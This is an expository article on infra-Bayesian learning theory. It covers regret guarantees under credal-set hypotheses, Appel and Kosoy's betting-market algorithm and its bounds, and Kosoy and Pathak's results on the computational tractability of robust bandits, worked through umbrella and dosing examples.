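Matolcsi asks whether low regret on a class of hypotheses ensures sensible behaviour in a world that no hypothesis in the class describes well. For ordinary bandit hypotheses, it does not. Suppose action Y loses 1 point, action X loses nothing, and the learner's actions do not affect the bits she observes. A foolish policy plays Y as long as the bits run 0, 1, 0, 1, … and switches permanently to X at the first exception. If the bits are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the pattern breaks after about two rounds on average, so the policy has almost no regret. If the bits always alternate, the policy loses a point every round.

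Replacing the precise distributions with credal sets doesn't remove the problem. In Matolcsi's second example, the learner also loses 10 points for each 1, whatever she does. (Dividing by 11 would bring the losses between 0 and 1.) Each hypothesis limits the chance of a 1 to some interval. If the upper limit is below 0.99, nature can't keep up the alternation for long, and the foolish policy wastes at most about 200 points over the whole run. If the limit is 0.99 or higher, the learner could lose at least 9.9 points a round if nature produced as many 1s as possible, but she would lose only 6 if nature alternated to keep her playing Y, 5 from the bits and 1 from Y. The foolish policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis.

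In the alternating world, the only true hypothesis is the one that allows every distribution, and it guarantees only that she loses at most 10 a round. She loses 6 when she could lose 5, which is within the bound.

Richer hypotheses can rule out more mistakes. Suppose the 1s fall exactly on the square-free positions, which are those not divisible by any square greater than 1. These make up 60.8% of all positions. No hypothesis with a finite memory describes this sequence exactly, but one can require a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the rest to nature. Under this hypothesis, nature can produce 1s in at most two thirds of the rounds, so a learner who always plays X never loses more than 6.67 points a round on average. If she played Y whenever she saw the square-free pattern, nature could use that pattern to make her lose 7.08 points a round, a regret of 0.41. Low regret therefore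 rules out this mistake. Without the rule about 9s, the guarantee would be 7.5, and she could make the mistake without any regret.

In these examples, a learner can make a mistake and still satisfy the regret bound whenever the mistake loses less reward than she gains from good luck that the true hypotheses don't explain. Matolcsi gives the example of a learner who has found that a hot stove always burns her hand. If enough pleasant things happen that none of her hypotheses can explain, she is already doing better than her guarantee, so the regret bound allows her to touch the stove again.

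One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses of the form "the stove burns, and everything else gives an average loss of at most c per round", for many values of c. Matolcsi objects that the average has to be taken over some period. A world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck eventually violates every limit set for a fixed number of rounds. The period can't be the learner's whole life either, because hypotheses that refer to its length can destroy learnability. For example, a learner would have to be burned for half her life to test the claim that a stove will then start turning things to gold.

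Weighting the hypotheses with a prior doesn't fully solve the problem. Matolcsi describes a learner who sees messages in Morse code promising a long stretch of good outcomes if she plays Y until round 1,000. The good outcomes don't come, and she sees a new message asking her to continue until round 10,000. With a contrived prior, an infra-Bayes-optimal learner may obey each time, and so may an ordinary Bayesian.

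A broad but natural prior may protect both. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian forecasting that considers every computable pattern and favours simple ones. If every second bit is 0, a version of this method learns to predict those zeros, however irregular the other bits are. It was an open question whether the method also learns the probability when every second bit is 0 with probability 80%. Infra-Bayesian theory was partly meant to deal with cases like these, so the result makes its advantage over a broad Bayesian prior less clear.

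Matolcsi concludes that the infra-Bayesian guarantees are fairly weak but better than the classical ones, which apply only to worlds that the hypothesis class describes exactly. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can specify a hypothesis class detailed enough to exclude such mistakes yet small enough for a realistic learner.

In the comments, Kosoy objected to the stove story. She argued that a learner touches the stove to explore hypotheses under which doing so is sometimes useful, and that nothing would be learnable without exploration. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish. She also thought it natural to assume that a rich and computationally manageable prior exists, because simple deep-learning algorithms do well in many fields.

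Matolcsi replied that the learner in the story had finished exploring, and that a change in the weather shouldn't weaken a guarantee about stoves. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove. She expected that a natural algorithm, which picks a plausible hypothesis and follows its best policy, would touch the stove only if the best policy for some plausible hypothesis did so. She then tried a stronger requirement, that the learner converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true hypothesis includes a little random noise. That requirement failed because several hypotheses can be true at once. One may be a more detailed version of another, and in general no policy is optimal for both.

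She tentatively concluded that a learner with a rich enough class can never finish learning that the stove always burns, since touching it might still help in some way the learner hasn't tested.

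## How an infra-Bayesian learner attains its bounds

Maximin regret is a standard for the learner's performance, but the learner still needs a method for meeting it. In Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, a betting market estimates what each action leads to, and a separate rule uses the market's prices to choose an action.

### A market with one bettor for each hypothesis

The market holds a total wealth of 1. Each of the N hypotheses has a bettor, who starts with 1/(2N). Almost all of the other half belongs to a pessimist, who profits when the prices imply too much reward. The last bettor, with a negligible stake, treats all outcomes as equally likely, which keeps every price above zero.

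Before each round, the market sets a price for every outcome of every action. The prices for one action add up to 1, so they form an ordinary probability distribution p. Each hypothesis M gives the same action a credal set, which may or may not contain p. To measure disagreement, the market finds the distribution q in the credal set that is closest to p and computes the squared Hellinger distance between them,

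d = 1 − the sum of √(p(o)q(o)) over all outcomes o.

The distance d between the distributions p and q is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. When outcome o occurs, the market multiplies the bettor's wealth by √(q(o)/p(o)) + d.

If the credal set contains p, then q equals p, d is 0 and the factor is 1, so a bettor bets nothing when its hypothesis permits the prices. The Bayes mixture of experts similarly multiplies each expert's weight by q(o)/p(o). An expert has only one q, but a credal set may contain many, so the market uses the one nearest to its prices.

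If we ignore the pessimist, the market sets the prices that minimize the bettors' wealth-weighted average of d. At the minimum, a tiny shift in the prices leaves the average unchanged. Appel and Kosoy show that this condition makes total wealth the same after every possible outcome.

Suppose there are only two bettors, with equal wealth. One claims that the chance of rain is at most 0.3, and the other claims that it is at least 0.6. The market prices rain at 0.448, and at that price d is 0.0117 for both bettors.

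| | Wealth of "at most 0.3" | Wealth of "at least 0.6" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| If it rains | 0.415 | 0.585 | 1 |
| If it stays dry | 0.569 | 0.431 | 1 |

After a wet day the price of rain rises to 0.474, because the second bettor now has more influence. A third bettor who claimed that the probability of rain is at most 0.5 would have accepted both prices and kept its wealth.

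### Why the prices become accurate

If a hypothesis is true, its bettor tends to gain whenever the prices fall outside its credal set. Let P be the distribution nature chooses, which lies in the set because the hypothesis is true. The reciprocal of the bettor's factor is at most √(p(o)/q(o)). Since the set is convex, it contains the line segment from q to P. No point on this segment is closer to p than q is, because q is the nearest point in the set. This implies that the average of √(p(o)/q(o)) under P is at most its average under q, which is 1 − d.

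The reciprocal of the bettor's wealth therefore shrinks on average by a factor of at least 1 − d in each round. Let D be the sum of the distances over all T rounds, where each round's distance is an average over the learner's action probabilities. By the argument behind Ville's inequality, the true hypothesis's bettor has at least δe^D/(2N) after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. But nobody can have more than all the money, which is 1. Hence

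D ≤ ln(2N/δ).

For 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability δ of 0.01, the total inaccuracy is at most 12.2, however long the run. The number of hypotheses contributes 6.9 to this bound, the failure probability contributes 4.6, and giving the hypotheses' bettors only half of the wealth contributes 0.7. With a million hypotheses, the bound would be 19.1.

If the true hypothesis limits the chance of rain to 0.3, a price of 0.448 adds 0.0117 to the total. The market can therefore make an error of this size on at most about 1,040 days. This holds however nature picks the chance of rain each morning, as long as it is at most 0.3.

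### Why accuracy is not enough

Prices can be perfectly accurate in this sense and still mislead the learner. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, a true hypothesis guarantees that an action earns at least 0.7. The action earns 0.8 every time, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. Because 0.9 is compatible with "at least 0.7", the hypothesis's bettor never bets against it. If another action guarantees 0.85, the learner may keep choosing the first one and lose 0.05 a round indefinitely. This can't happen with a precise hypothesis, because accurate prices would have to predict the actual reward of 0.8.

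The pessimist prevents such errors. After each round, the market multiplies his wealth by 1 + η(predicted reward − actual reward), where η = √(ln 2/T) and T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0083, and a constant overestimate of 0.1 would multiply his wealth by about 4,100. He starts with about half the money, so his wealth can only about double, and the overestimate cannot last that long.

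With the pessimist in the market, total wealth stays constant only if prices also respond to him. The quantity that the market minimizes therefore includes a small multiple of the action's predicted reward, weighted by his wealth. As he grows richer, he pulls the prediction down. In the example, the prediction can fall from 0.9 to 0.7 without leaving the true credal set, so the hypothesis's bettor does not bet against the change.

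Since the pessimist can at most double his money, the predicted rewards exceed the actual rewards by a total of at most 2√(T ln 2), which is 167 for 10,000 rounds. The learner needs a guarantee about expected rewards, and actual rewards include luck. Allowing for luck with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality adds √(2T ln(1/δ)), which is 303 for δ = 0.01. So with probability at least 99%, the market's total optimism over 10,000 rounds is at most 470, or 0.047 a round. Over a million rounds, the bound is 0.0047 a round.

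This limit on optimism grows like √T, while the limit on inaccuracy does not grow with T. Ruling out excessive optimism can therefore account for much of the regret bound, even when the learner has very few hypotheses.

### The link to logical induction

Appel and Kosoy took the idea of a market from defensive forecasting, from Kosoy's earlier forecaster for incomplete models, and from logical induction. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as claims about remote digits of π. Traders buy and sell tickets that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

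As in defensive forecasting, the prices make the bettors' bets cancel out, so their total wealth stays constant. The main difference from logical induction is that the estimator has a finite list of bettors and a numerical bound for every T, whereas a logical inductor has to deal with every efficient trader and its guarantees are asymptotic.

Kosoy finds the connection encouraging because infra-Bayesian theory and logical induction both grew out of work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts one could in principle compute. The connection is still partial, since bettors in the estimator bet on the results of actions rather than on mathematical statements. Kosoy thinks a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would need metacognition, an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning.

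### From prices to actions

The learner cannot simply choose the action with the highest predicted reward. The limit on inaccuracy weights each action by the probability that she takes it, so the prices for an action she never takes can be completely wrong.

Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, and a risky action earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Hypothesis A puts no limit on the chance of winning, so its maximin value is 0.5. Under hypothesis B, the chance is at least 0.7, so its maximin value is 0.7. The market's current prediction is a 0.3 chance of winning.

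If the learner always plays safe and B is true, she loses 0.2 a round and never finds out. If she always takes the risk and A is true, nature can make the prediction come true, and she again loses 0.2 a round. So she should take the risk occasionally. If B is true, either the market price is then corrected or the bettor on B makes money.

The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well the learner can balance these risks. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for precise hypotheses. They considered every hypothesis whose squared distance from the estimate, averaged over the learner's action probabilities, is at most some ε². She can barely tell such a hypothesis from the estimate by her observations, so she should choose probabilities that give her low regret against all of them. The coefficient is the largest regret per round she can still face with the best choice of probabilities.

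Appel and Kosoy adapted this definition to credal sets:

- The distance measures only how far the estimate lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. An estimate inside the set has distance zero, since a world that matched the estimate would be consistent with the hypothesis.
- The shortfall compares the hypothesis's maximin value with the reward that the estimate predicts. Foster and colleagues had used the reward that the hypothesis itself predicts.
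- A hypothesis beyond distance ε² still counts, but with less weight. An imaginary opponent assigns weights that add up to at most 1 and keep the weighted average distance within ε². A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can have weight one half.

With a sharp cutoff, Appel and Kosoy could not guarantee anything about hypotheses just beyond it. They call their version the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.

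In the example, let q be the probability of taking the risky action. The learner's predicted reward is 0.5 − 0.2q. Her shortfall is 0.2q against A and 0.2 + 0.2q against B. The distance to A is zero, and the distance to B is 0.083q, so the opponent can give B a weight of at most ε²/(0.083q). The average shortfall is then

0.2q + 0.2ε²/(0.083q).

The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the loss from missing B. Their sum is smallest at q = 3.46ε, where it equals 1.38ε. With two hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the algorithm sets ε to 0.024. The learner then takes the risky action 8.5% of the time, and the coefficient is 0.034. It would be 0.2 if she always took the same action.

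### The regret theorem

In each round, the algorithm finds the action probabilities that achieve the coefficient for the current prices, and then draws an action. It drops a hypothesis once its total distance from the prices exceeds β = ln(2N/δ), the limit on inaccuracy, since a true hypothesis exceeds this limit with probability at most δ. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for every true hypothesis in the class,

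regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here α is the limit on optimism, and dec(ε) is the coefficient for the prices that are worst for the learner.

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is the predicted reward minus the expected reward under nature's actual choice, and it adds up to at most α over all rounds. The second is the maximin value minus the predicted reward. If the true hypothesis is within squared distance ε² of the prices, this part is at most dec(ε). If the squared distance is k times as large, the opponent can still give the true hypothesis a weight of 1/k, so this part is at most k × dec(ε). The squared distances add up to at most β, which is Tε², so large values of k are rare and this part adds up to at most 2T × dec(ε). The limits on inaccuracy and optimism may each fail with probability δ, and a failure adds at most T to the regret.

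Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and the coefficient is 1.5ε. Over 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.01, the bound is 1,048 + 470 + 200 = 1,718, or about 0.17 a round. Over a million rounds, with δ = 0.001, the bound per round falls to about 0.019. The market accounts for more than a quarter of the total in both cases.

The bound's growth depends on how fast the coefficient shrinks with ε. Since ε is roughly 1/√T, a coefficient proportional to ε gives a regret bound of order √T, and a coefficient that shrinks more slowly gives a larger bound.

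Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. Nature picks the estimate that is worst for the learner as a decoy. Under each hypothesis, it answers every action with the distribution closest to the decoy among those the hypothesis permits. If these distributions are close enough together, the learner can't tell which hypothesis is true even after T rounds. She behaves almost as if the decoy were the real world, and therefore does badly under at least one hypothesis. The argument requires hypotheses much closer to the decoy than 1/√T, which weakens the bound.

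| The coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | The two for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | Theorem does not apply | 1,000 and none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 31,600 and 1,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 100,000 and 31,600 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the difficulty of estimation. Foster and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for precise hypotheses nearly match, so the gap here is a weakness of the robust theory. The bounds still settle which classes are learnable in Appel and Kosoy's sense. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the market's errors grow more slowly than T. No algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

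### Infinitely many hypotheses

The limit of ln(2N/δ) is useless for an infinite class, so Appel and Kosoy choose a finite number of representatives such that every hypothesis is close to one of them. They enlarge each representative's credal sets to include every distribution within a small distance r. If a hypothesis is true, the enlarged version of its nearest representative is also true, because the enlarged sets contain every distribution the hypothesis allows. With n representatives, the total inaccuracy is at most 2 ln(2n/δ) + 8Tr². For precise hypotheses the usual proof is more complicated, because there may be no representative that is exactly true.

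Robust linear bandits are the main application. Each hypothesis is a point z in a Z-dimensional space and imposes W linear equations on the outcome probabilities. In Kosoy's traffic example, a single equation fixes the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema.

Kosoy's first bound for this setting, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, was of order

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT),

ignoring logarithms. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the hypothesis. The number s measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of all distributions. If the angle is small, a slight error in the equations can greatly change what nature may do.

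Appel and Kosoy's theorem replaces Z² with Z in the regret bound. Their coefficient is proportional to √(WZ) × ε, up to logarithms and the factors involving R and s. The market's total inaccuracy is about Z ln T, so ε is about √(Z/T), and multiplying by T gives Z√(WT). Regret grows with dimension in the same way in ordinary linear bandits. For ten dimensions, the change reduces the bound by a factor of ten. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or outcomes. Appel and Kosoy also apply the theorem to robust Markov decision processes, where the outcome of one move affects the next.

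However, the market is far too large to run. If Z is 10, R and s are both 1, and r is 0.01, the bound on the number of representatives is about 10⁵⁹. The regret depends only on the logarithm of this number, 136, but a computer would have to update every bettor's wealth in every round. Appel and Kosoy do not address this problem.

### An algorithm that runs in polynomial time

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case. The learner chooses an arm x from a ball and sees an outcome y in another ball, and her reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy for each arm. Nature may choose any outcome distribution whose mean satisfies them.

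For example, the arm might be a number x between −1 and 1, the outcome a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward y₂. Under the true hypothesis, y₁ is 0.5x on average, and nature may choose y₂ freely within the disc. For a given arm, the expected outcome lies on a vertical chord of the disc, and in the worst case it is at the bottom of that chord.

The position of the line affects how precisely the learner must know the equations. At y₁ = 0.5, misplacing the line by 0.01 changes the worst-case reward by only about 0.006. At y₁ = 0.99, the same error can change it by 0.14, because the line barely crosses the disc. Kosoy and Pathak therefore require every line to cross the disc with some margin S between 0 and 1. The regret bound depends on the reciprocal of S, as it does on the reciprocal of the angle s.

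The learner records the list (1, x, y₁, y₂) using her average outcomes, rather than trying to identify the equations directly. The true averages all lie in a flat subspace determined by the equations. Outcomes vary randomly, so she can never be sure of the subspace's exact directions. She therefore keeps an ellipsoid that approximates what she has seen, long in the directions in which she has already observed outcomes and thin in the others.

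The simpler algorithm plays each arm for a block of n rounds:

1. For each arm, the learner treats the average outcomes inside the ellipsoid as those nature may choose.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, she plays it. Otherwise she plays the arm with the best worst-case reward.
3. If the block's average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, she expands the ellipsoid in that direction.

The ellipsoid contains little that nature could not do, so the learner's estimate of each arm's worst case is never much too low. If the block's average is inside the ellipsoid, her average reward was at least the worst case she expected, which is at least the maximin value minus about 1/√n. If it is outside, she may have lost up to n times the range of the reward, but the ellipsoid's volume then grows by at least a constant factor, which can happen only about log n times. Her total regret is therefore of order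 n log n + T/√n, and setting n = T^(2/3) makes this of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

The learner does not need to learn everything about the equations. If nature never uses some of its freedom, the ellipsoid stays thin in that direction, and she may overestimate an arm's worst case. This doesn't increase her regret, because nature isn't using that freedom to hurt her.

A more flexible version improves the rate to √T. The learner considers every outcome in the ball, including those outside the ellipsoid, but adds to each outcome's reward a penalty that grows with the outcome's distance from what she has seen. She picks the arm with the best worst-case adjusted reward. After every round, she recomputes the block's average outcome and measures its distance from what she had seen. She ends the block as soon as the block's length times the square of this distance reaches 1. A block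 may therefore last only a few rounds if the arm's outcomes are surprising, but can last for the rest of the run if they are as expected. With a penalty of size λ, each block adds about λ to the regret, and the remaining regret is about T/λ. There are about log T blocks, so λ = √T gives a regret of order √T up to logarithms.

No algorithm has a better rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves and that the AI model GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to √T.

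The learner still has to compute the best arm, which is difficult because each arm's score involves a minimum over nature's outcomes. By convex duality, this minimum equals a maximum over another set of variables, so the learner can solve a single maximization problem over the arms and these variables. The problem is not convex, but it has only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions there are. In 2016 Daniel Bienstock gave an algorithm that solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

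The explicit constants are very large. With ten-dimensional arms and outcomes, unit balls, S = 1 and a reward that depends only on the outcome and ranges from −1 to 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 60 trillion rounds. The theorem shows that the problem is tractable in principle, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for runs of realistic length.

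### Small changes that make the problem intractable

The efficient algorithm depends on the rounded shapes of the two sets. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This case is natural because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the way an outcome enters the equations may depend on the arm.

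The difficulty in the polytope result comes from the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the corners of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. No known algorithm solves this efficiently for all networks. Kosoy and Pathak give the arm one coordinate between −1 and 1 for each corner. The outcome has one coordinate for each link, which the equations make proportional to the difference between the arm's coordinates at the link's two ends. The reward is an extra outcome coordinate, which nature sets as low as the ball allows. Larger differences leave less room in the ball for nature to lower the reward, so the best arm sets every coordinate to −1 or 1 and cuts as many links as possible. For a triangle, the worst-case reward is −1 with all three corners in one group and −0.972 with two links cut.

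The learner would face this difficulty even if she knew the true hypothesis. Finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is called planning, and we could use an efficient learner to do it by simulating nature's worst replies, running the learner against them, and picking the arm played in a random round. If the learner's regret per round is small, this arm is probably close to the best. An efficient learner for these cases would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

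If the arms form a simplex, the learner only has to run Exp3 on its corners, which gives regret of order √(dT) up to logarithms, where d is the dimension of the arm space. This works because each corner's expected reward in every round is at least its worst-case value, so a learner who nearly matches the best corner in hindsight also nearly reaches the maximin value. The same approach would be impractical for a cube in 100 dimensions, which has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

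Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis class for which a computer can quickly find the best arm when the hypothesis is known, but which no algorithm can learn efficiently under standard assumptions about computation. It remains open which other classes have efficient learners, and whether the ellipsoid methods extend to the general setting of Appel and Kosoy's theorem.

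## The three guarantees compared on one decision problem

Suppose the walker with the umbrella goes out on 10,000 days and learns each evening whether it rained. Carrying the umbrella earns 0.5 in any weather, while leaving it at home earns 1 on a dry day and 0 in the rain. Nature may change the chance of rain every morning, subject only to the rule that each day is dry with probability at least 0.7, whatever has happened before.

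Exponential weights with two actions has a hindsight regret of at most √(10,000 × ln 2 / 2), or about 59. Under the rule, always leaving the umbrella earns at least 7,000 in expectation, so the walker secures at least about 6,941 in expectation, even if she has never considered the rule. If 90% of the days turn out dry, she secures about 8,941. The two rewards differ by only 0.5 on any day, and a learning rate set for that spread would halve the regret bound. If she saw only her own reward, she would learn nothing about the weather on days when she carried the umbrella, but Exp3 would still secure about 6,833.

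Maximin regret measured by the 0.7 hypothesis alone guarantees 7,000 minus a term that grows more slowly than T, however dry the weather is. The size of that term depends on the algorithm and on the other hypotheses in the class. Suppose the class contains ten hypotheses of the form "dry with probability at least θ", with θ running from 0.1 to 1. The walker gives up no reward to explore, because she sees the weather whatever she does. Even so, the general regret theorem of Appel and Kosoy only bounds the regret at about 1,450 over 10,000 days (with a failure probability of 0.001), which leaves a guarantee of 5,550. The theorem also covers much harder problems, so the algorithm may do better on this one.

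The class of ten also contains the hypothesis "at least 0.9". If nature's chance of a dry day never falls below 0.9, the benchmark rises to 9,000. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.9 on 9,900 days and 0.7 on the other 100. The strongest true hypothesis in the class is then "at least 0.7", and the benchmark drops back to 7,000. Always leaving the umbrella at home still has an expected score of 8,980, so exponential weights guarantees about 8,921. The 100 worse days therefore lower the hindsight guarantee by 20 points and the maximin guarantee by 2,000.

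### Why a hindsight bound is also a maximin bound

The umbrella is an instance of a general relation, which is derived here from the definitions and not quoted from a published theorem.

Let M be a true hypothesis, V its maximin value, and a* an action that attains V. Suppose a learner's expected hindsight regret against each fixed action is at most R.

1. In each round nature has some reply ready for every action. Because M is true, its reply to a* is a distribution in the credal set M(a*).
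2. Every distribution in that set gives a* an expected reward of at least V. This holds after every possible history, so a* would earn at least TV on average over T rounds.
3. The learner earns at most R less than a*.

Therefore

E[learner's total reward] ≥ E[total reward of a*] − R ≥ TV − R,

and her maximin regret against M is at most R. The argument applies to every true hypothesis at once. It needs a regret bound only against an action named in advance, which is weaker than a bound against whichever action turns out best in hindsight. Bandit theorists call the weaker quantity pseudo-regret.

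In infra-Bayesian theory, nature can see the learner's action before replying. This does no harm, because step 2 depends on how nature would have replied to a* in that round, given the history that actually occurred. If nature answers every prediction with the opposite bit, each fixed prediction would also have failed in every round, so the learner has no regret.

Unlike maximin regret, a hindsight bound also combines hypotheses. In the example with drizzle and storms, where two hypotheses together guaranteed 0.65 a day, exponential weights guarantees a total of about 6,441 over 10,000 days, even if the combined hypothesis is not listed.

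The converse fails. Suppose a walker leaves the umbrella at home when her average reward is below 0.7 and carries it otherwise. Under the 0.7 hypothesis, leaving it earns at least 0.7 on average on the days she is behind, and on the other days carrying it only reduces a surplus. She therefore ends at most about 40 points short of 7,000 on average, so her maximin regret against that hypothesis is small. But if 90% of the days are dry, she carries the umbrella about half the time and still finishes near 7,000, when always leaving it at home would have earned 9,000.

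For a problem with few actions, hindsight regret is the stronger guarantee and needs weaker assumptions. Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets aside the case of a limited number of arms because adversarial bandit algorithms can handle it, and studies classes of hypotheses with more structure.

### What hypotheses add when there are many actions

In one of the thesis's examples, a doctor sets a patient's doses of several drugs every month. The patient may have any of three symptoms, A, B and C. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses in a known way, apart from one number that differs between patients. The chance of symptom C depends on the doses and on which of the other two symptoms are present, with another unknown number for each of the four combinations of A and B. Symptom B is unpredictable and may depend on the patient's whole history. The doctor wants the doses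 that do best under the worst possible pattern of symptom B.

With three drugs and ten possible doses of each, the doctor has 1,000 actions. The Exp3 regret bound, √(2TK ln K), is uninformative for about the first 13,800 months because it exceeds T. The usual remedy for many actions is to assume that in each round the reward is a linear function of the action. Regret then grows as D√T, up to a logarithmic factor, where D is the number of dimensions. She can't assume linearity, because symptom B might flare up as soon as one dose crosses some threshold.

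The infra-Bayesian hypothesis instead requires the credal set to depend on the doses in a regular way, but leaves nature free to react irregularly within the set. The doctor has to learn only five numbers, which determine the worst case for all 1,000 actions. More generally, an action matters only if it is the best one under some hypothesis. The useful actions therefore have at most as many dimensions as the hypothesis class, and the regret bound does not depend on the number of actions.

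The constants are much worse, however. Even with the dimensions and both geometric factors set to 1, the most favourable round figures, direct calculation shows that Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust linear bandits gives no useful guarantee for the first several million rounds. Both guarantees are useless to the doctor in practice, and the advantage of the infra-Bayesian one is how it scales with the number of possible treatments.

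Kosoy's thesis also finds a case in which regret grows more slowly, only like a power of ln T. In this case, whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis leads the learner to a wrong action, the average outcomes that hypothesis permits for the action lie at least a distance g from those the true hypothesis permits, so the learner's mistakes show up quickly in the outcomes. Some repeated two-player games with an unknown payoff table meet this condition. For adversarial bandits with a finite number of arms, no algorithm has a logarithmic guarantee of this kind.

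### Learning from outcomes as well as rewards

In the infra-Bayesian setting, the learner sees the whole outcome of her action, and the reward is a number computed from that outcome. The difference between outcome and reward matters in an example with three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, where outcome 2 gives reward 1 and the others give reward 0. The distributions over these outcomes form a triangle with the uniform distribution at its centre. The learner chooses an angle, and nature may then choose any distribution on the line through the centre whose direction is that angle plus an unknown offset.

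If the line is parallel to the side joining outcomes 0 and 1, outcome 2 has probability 1/3, the maximin value, whichever point on it nature chooses. If the dial is 10 degrees off, nature can reduce the expected reward to 0.26, and at 30 degrees off it can reduce it to 0. A learner who records only rewards sees only how often outcome 2 occurs. From a frequency of 0.26 she can infer that the dial is wrong, but the error could be 10 degrees or 40, in either direction. If she also records how often 0 and 1 occur, she knows a point on the line, and that point and the centre determine the line's direction. Nature can prevent this only by staying at the centre, where she still earns 1/3.

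Partial monitoring, an older branch of bandit theory, also studies learners who receive signals other than the reward. Kosoy and Pathak note that it uses the usual benchmarks, such as the best fixed action in hindsight.

Richer outcomes also affect which hypotheses a learner can use. In the robust linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, each credal set must consist of the distributions that satisfy some equations. "Dry with probability at least 0.7" is an inequality, so it doesn't qualify. According to the thesis, simple problems whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. One difficulty is that an average reward of 0.9 is compatible with both "at least 0.7" and "at least 0.8", so the learner can't infer from it which hypothesis is true or what the untried actions guarantee.

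The walker can sometimes replace the inequality with an equation by observing the weather in more detail. Suppose each day is sunny with probability exactly 0.7, and nature divides the remaining 0.3 between dry clouds and rain in any way it likes. Leaving the umbrella at home still guarantees 0.7, but the hypothesis now fixes the probability of sun, which she can estimate by recording sun, cloud and rain separately. She can't estimate it from her reward alone, because the reward is the same on sunny and cloudy days.

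### What betting adds

The infra-Bayesian guarantee of 7,000 depends on the rule being true, and a bettor can test the rule over the same days. He buys rain tickets at 0.3, as in his earlier test of the same claim. Suppose it actually rains with probability 0.4 every day, and he stakes one seventh of his capital each morning, the best fraction for that chance of rain. His capital typically passes 1,000 times its starting value after about 300 days. If the rule is true, the probability that his capital ever grows that much is at most 1 in 1,000, by Ville's inequality.

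By then the walker has good reason to stop expecting 7,000. Among the ten hypotheses, the strongest still true is "at least 0.6", with a benchmark of 6,000. The hindsight guarantee does not depend on the rule, and exponential weights secures about 5,941. The regret bound limits how much the walker loses relative to a benchmark. The betting test earns her no reward, but it gives evidence about whether the benchmark she had in mind applies.

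Betting methods can also produce forecasts for her to act on. Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of dry weather every morning, and she leaves the umbrella at home whenever that chance is above one half. Her regret is then at most the forecaster's classical calibration error. She differs from a person who always carries the umbrella only on the days she leaves it at home, when leaving it is the better choice according to the forecasts. She can do worse than that person only by as much as the forecasts overstate the number of dry days, and the calibration error limits this. The same argument applies to a person who never carries one.

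Sergiu Hart's minimax argument shows that some randomized forecaster using 34 evenly spaced values keeps this error to about 443 over 10,000 days, whatever the weather. Under the rule, the walker then earns at least about 6,557. This is less than the 6,941 from exponential weights, but the forecaster does not need to know how she will use the forecasts. A neighbour whose safe option earns 0.8 instead of 0.5 can use the same forecasts, going without protection only when the forecast is above 80%, and her regret is also at most about 443. With exponential weights, each of them would have to run her own learner.

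### Adversaries with a known limit

Online learning has its own intermediate cases between a nature that may do anything and one that draws from a single distribution. In *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) restrict nature in each round to a convex set of distributions. The set may depend on nature's past moves but not on the learner's. The learner knows the sets and is still compared with the best fixed expert in hindsight. This is ordinary online learning if the sets contain every distribution, and ordinary statistics if each contains the same single distribution.

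Minimax duality still holds when only some distributions are permitted, but a limit on nature helps only if it excludes the distributions that force high regret. Suppose the walker knows that every day is dry with probability at least 0.7. She always leaves the umbrella at home, and her expected hindsight regret is practically zero, because the chance that most of the 10,000 days are wet is below e^(−800). If she knows only that the probability of a dry day is between 0.4 and 0.6, nature can still toss a fair coin every day, and no learner can keep her expected regret below about 20.

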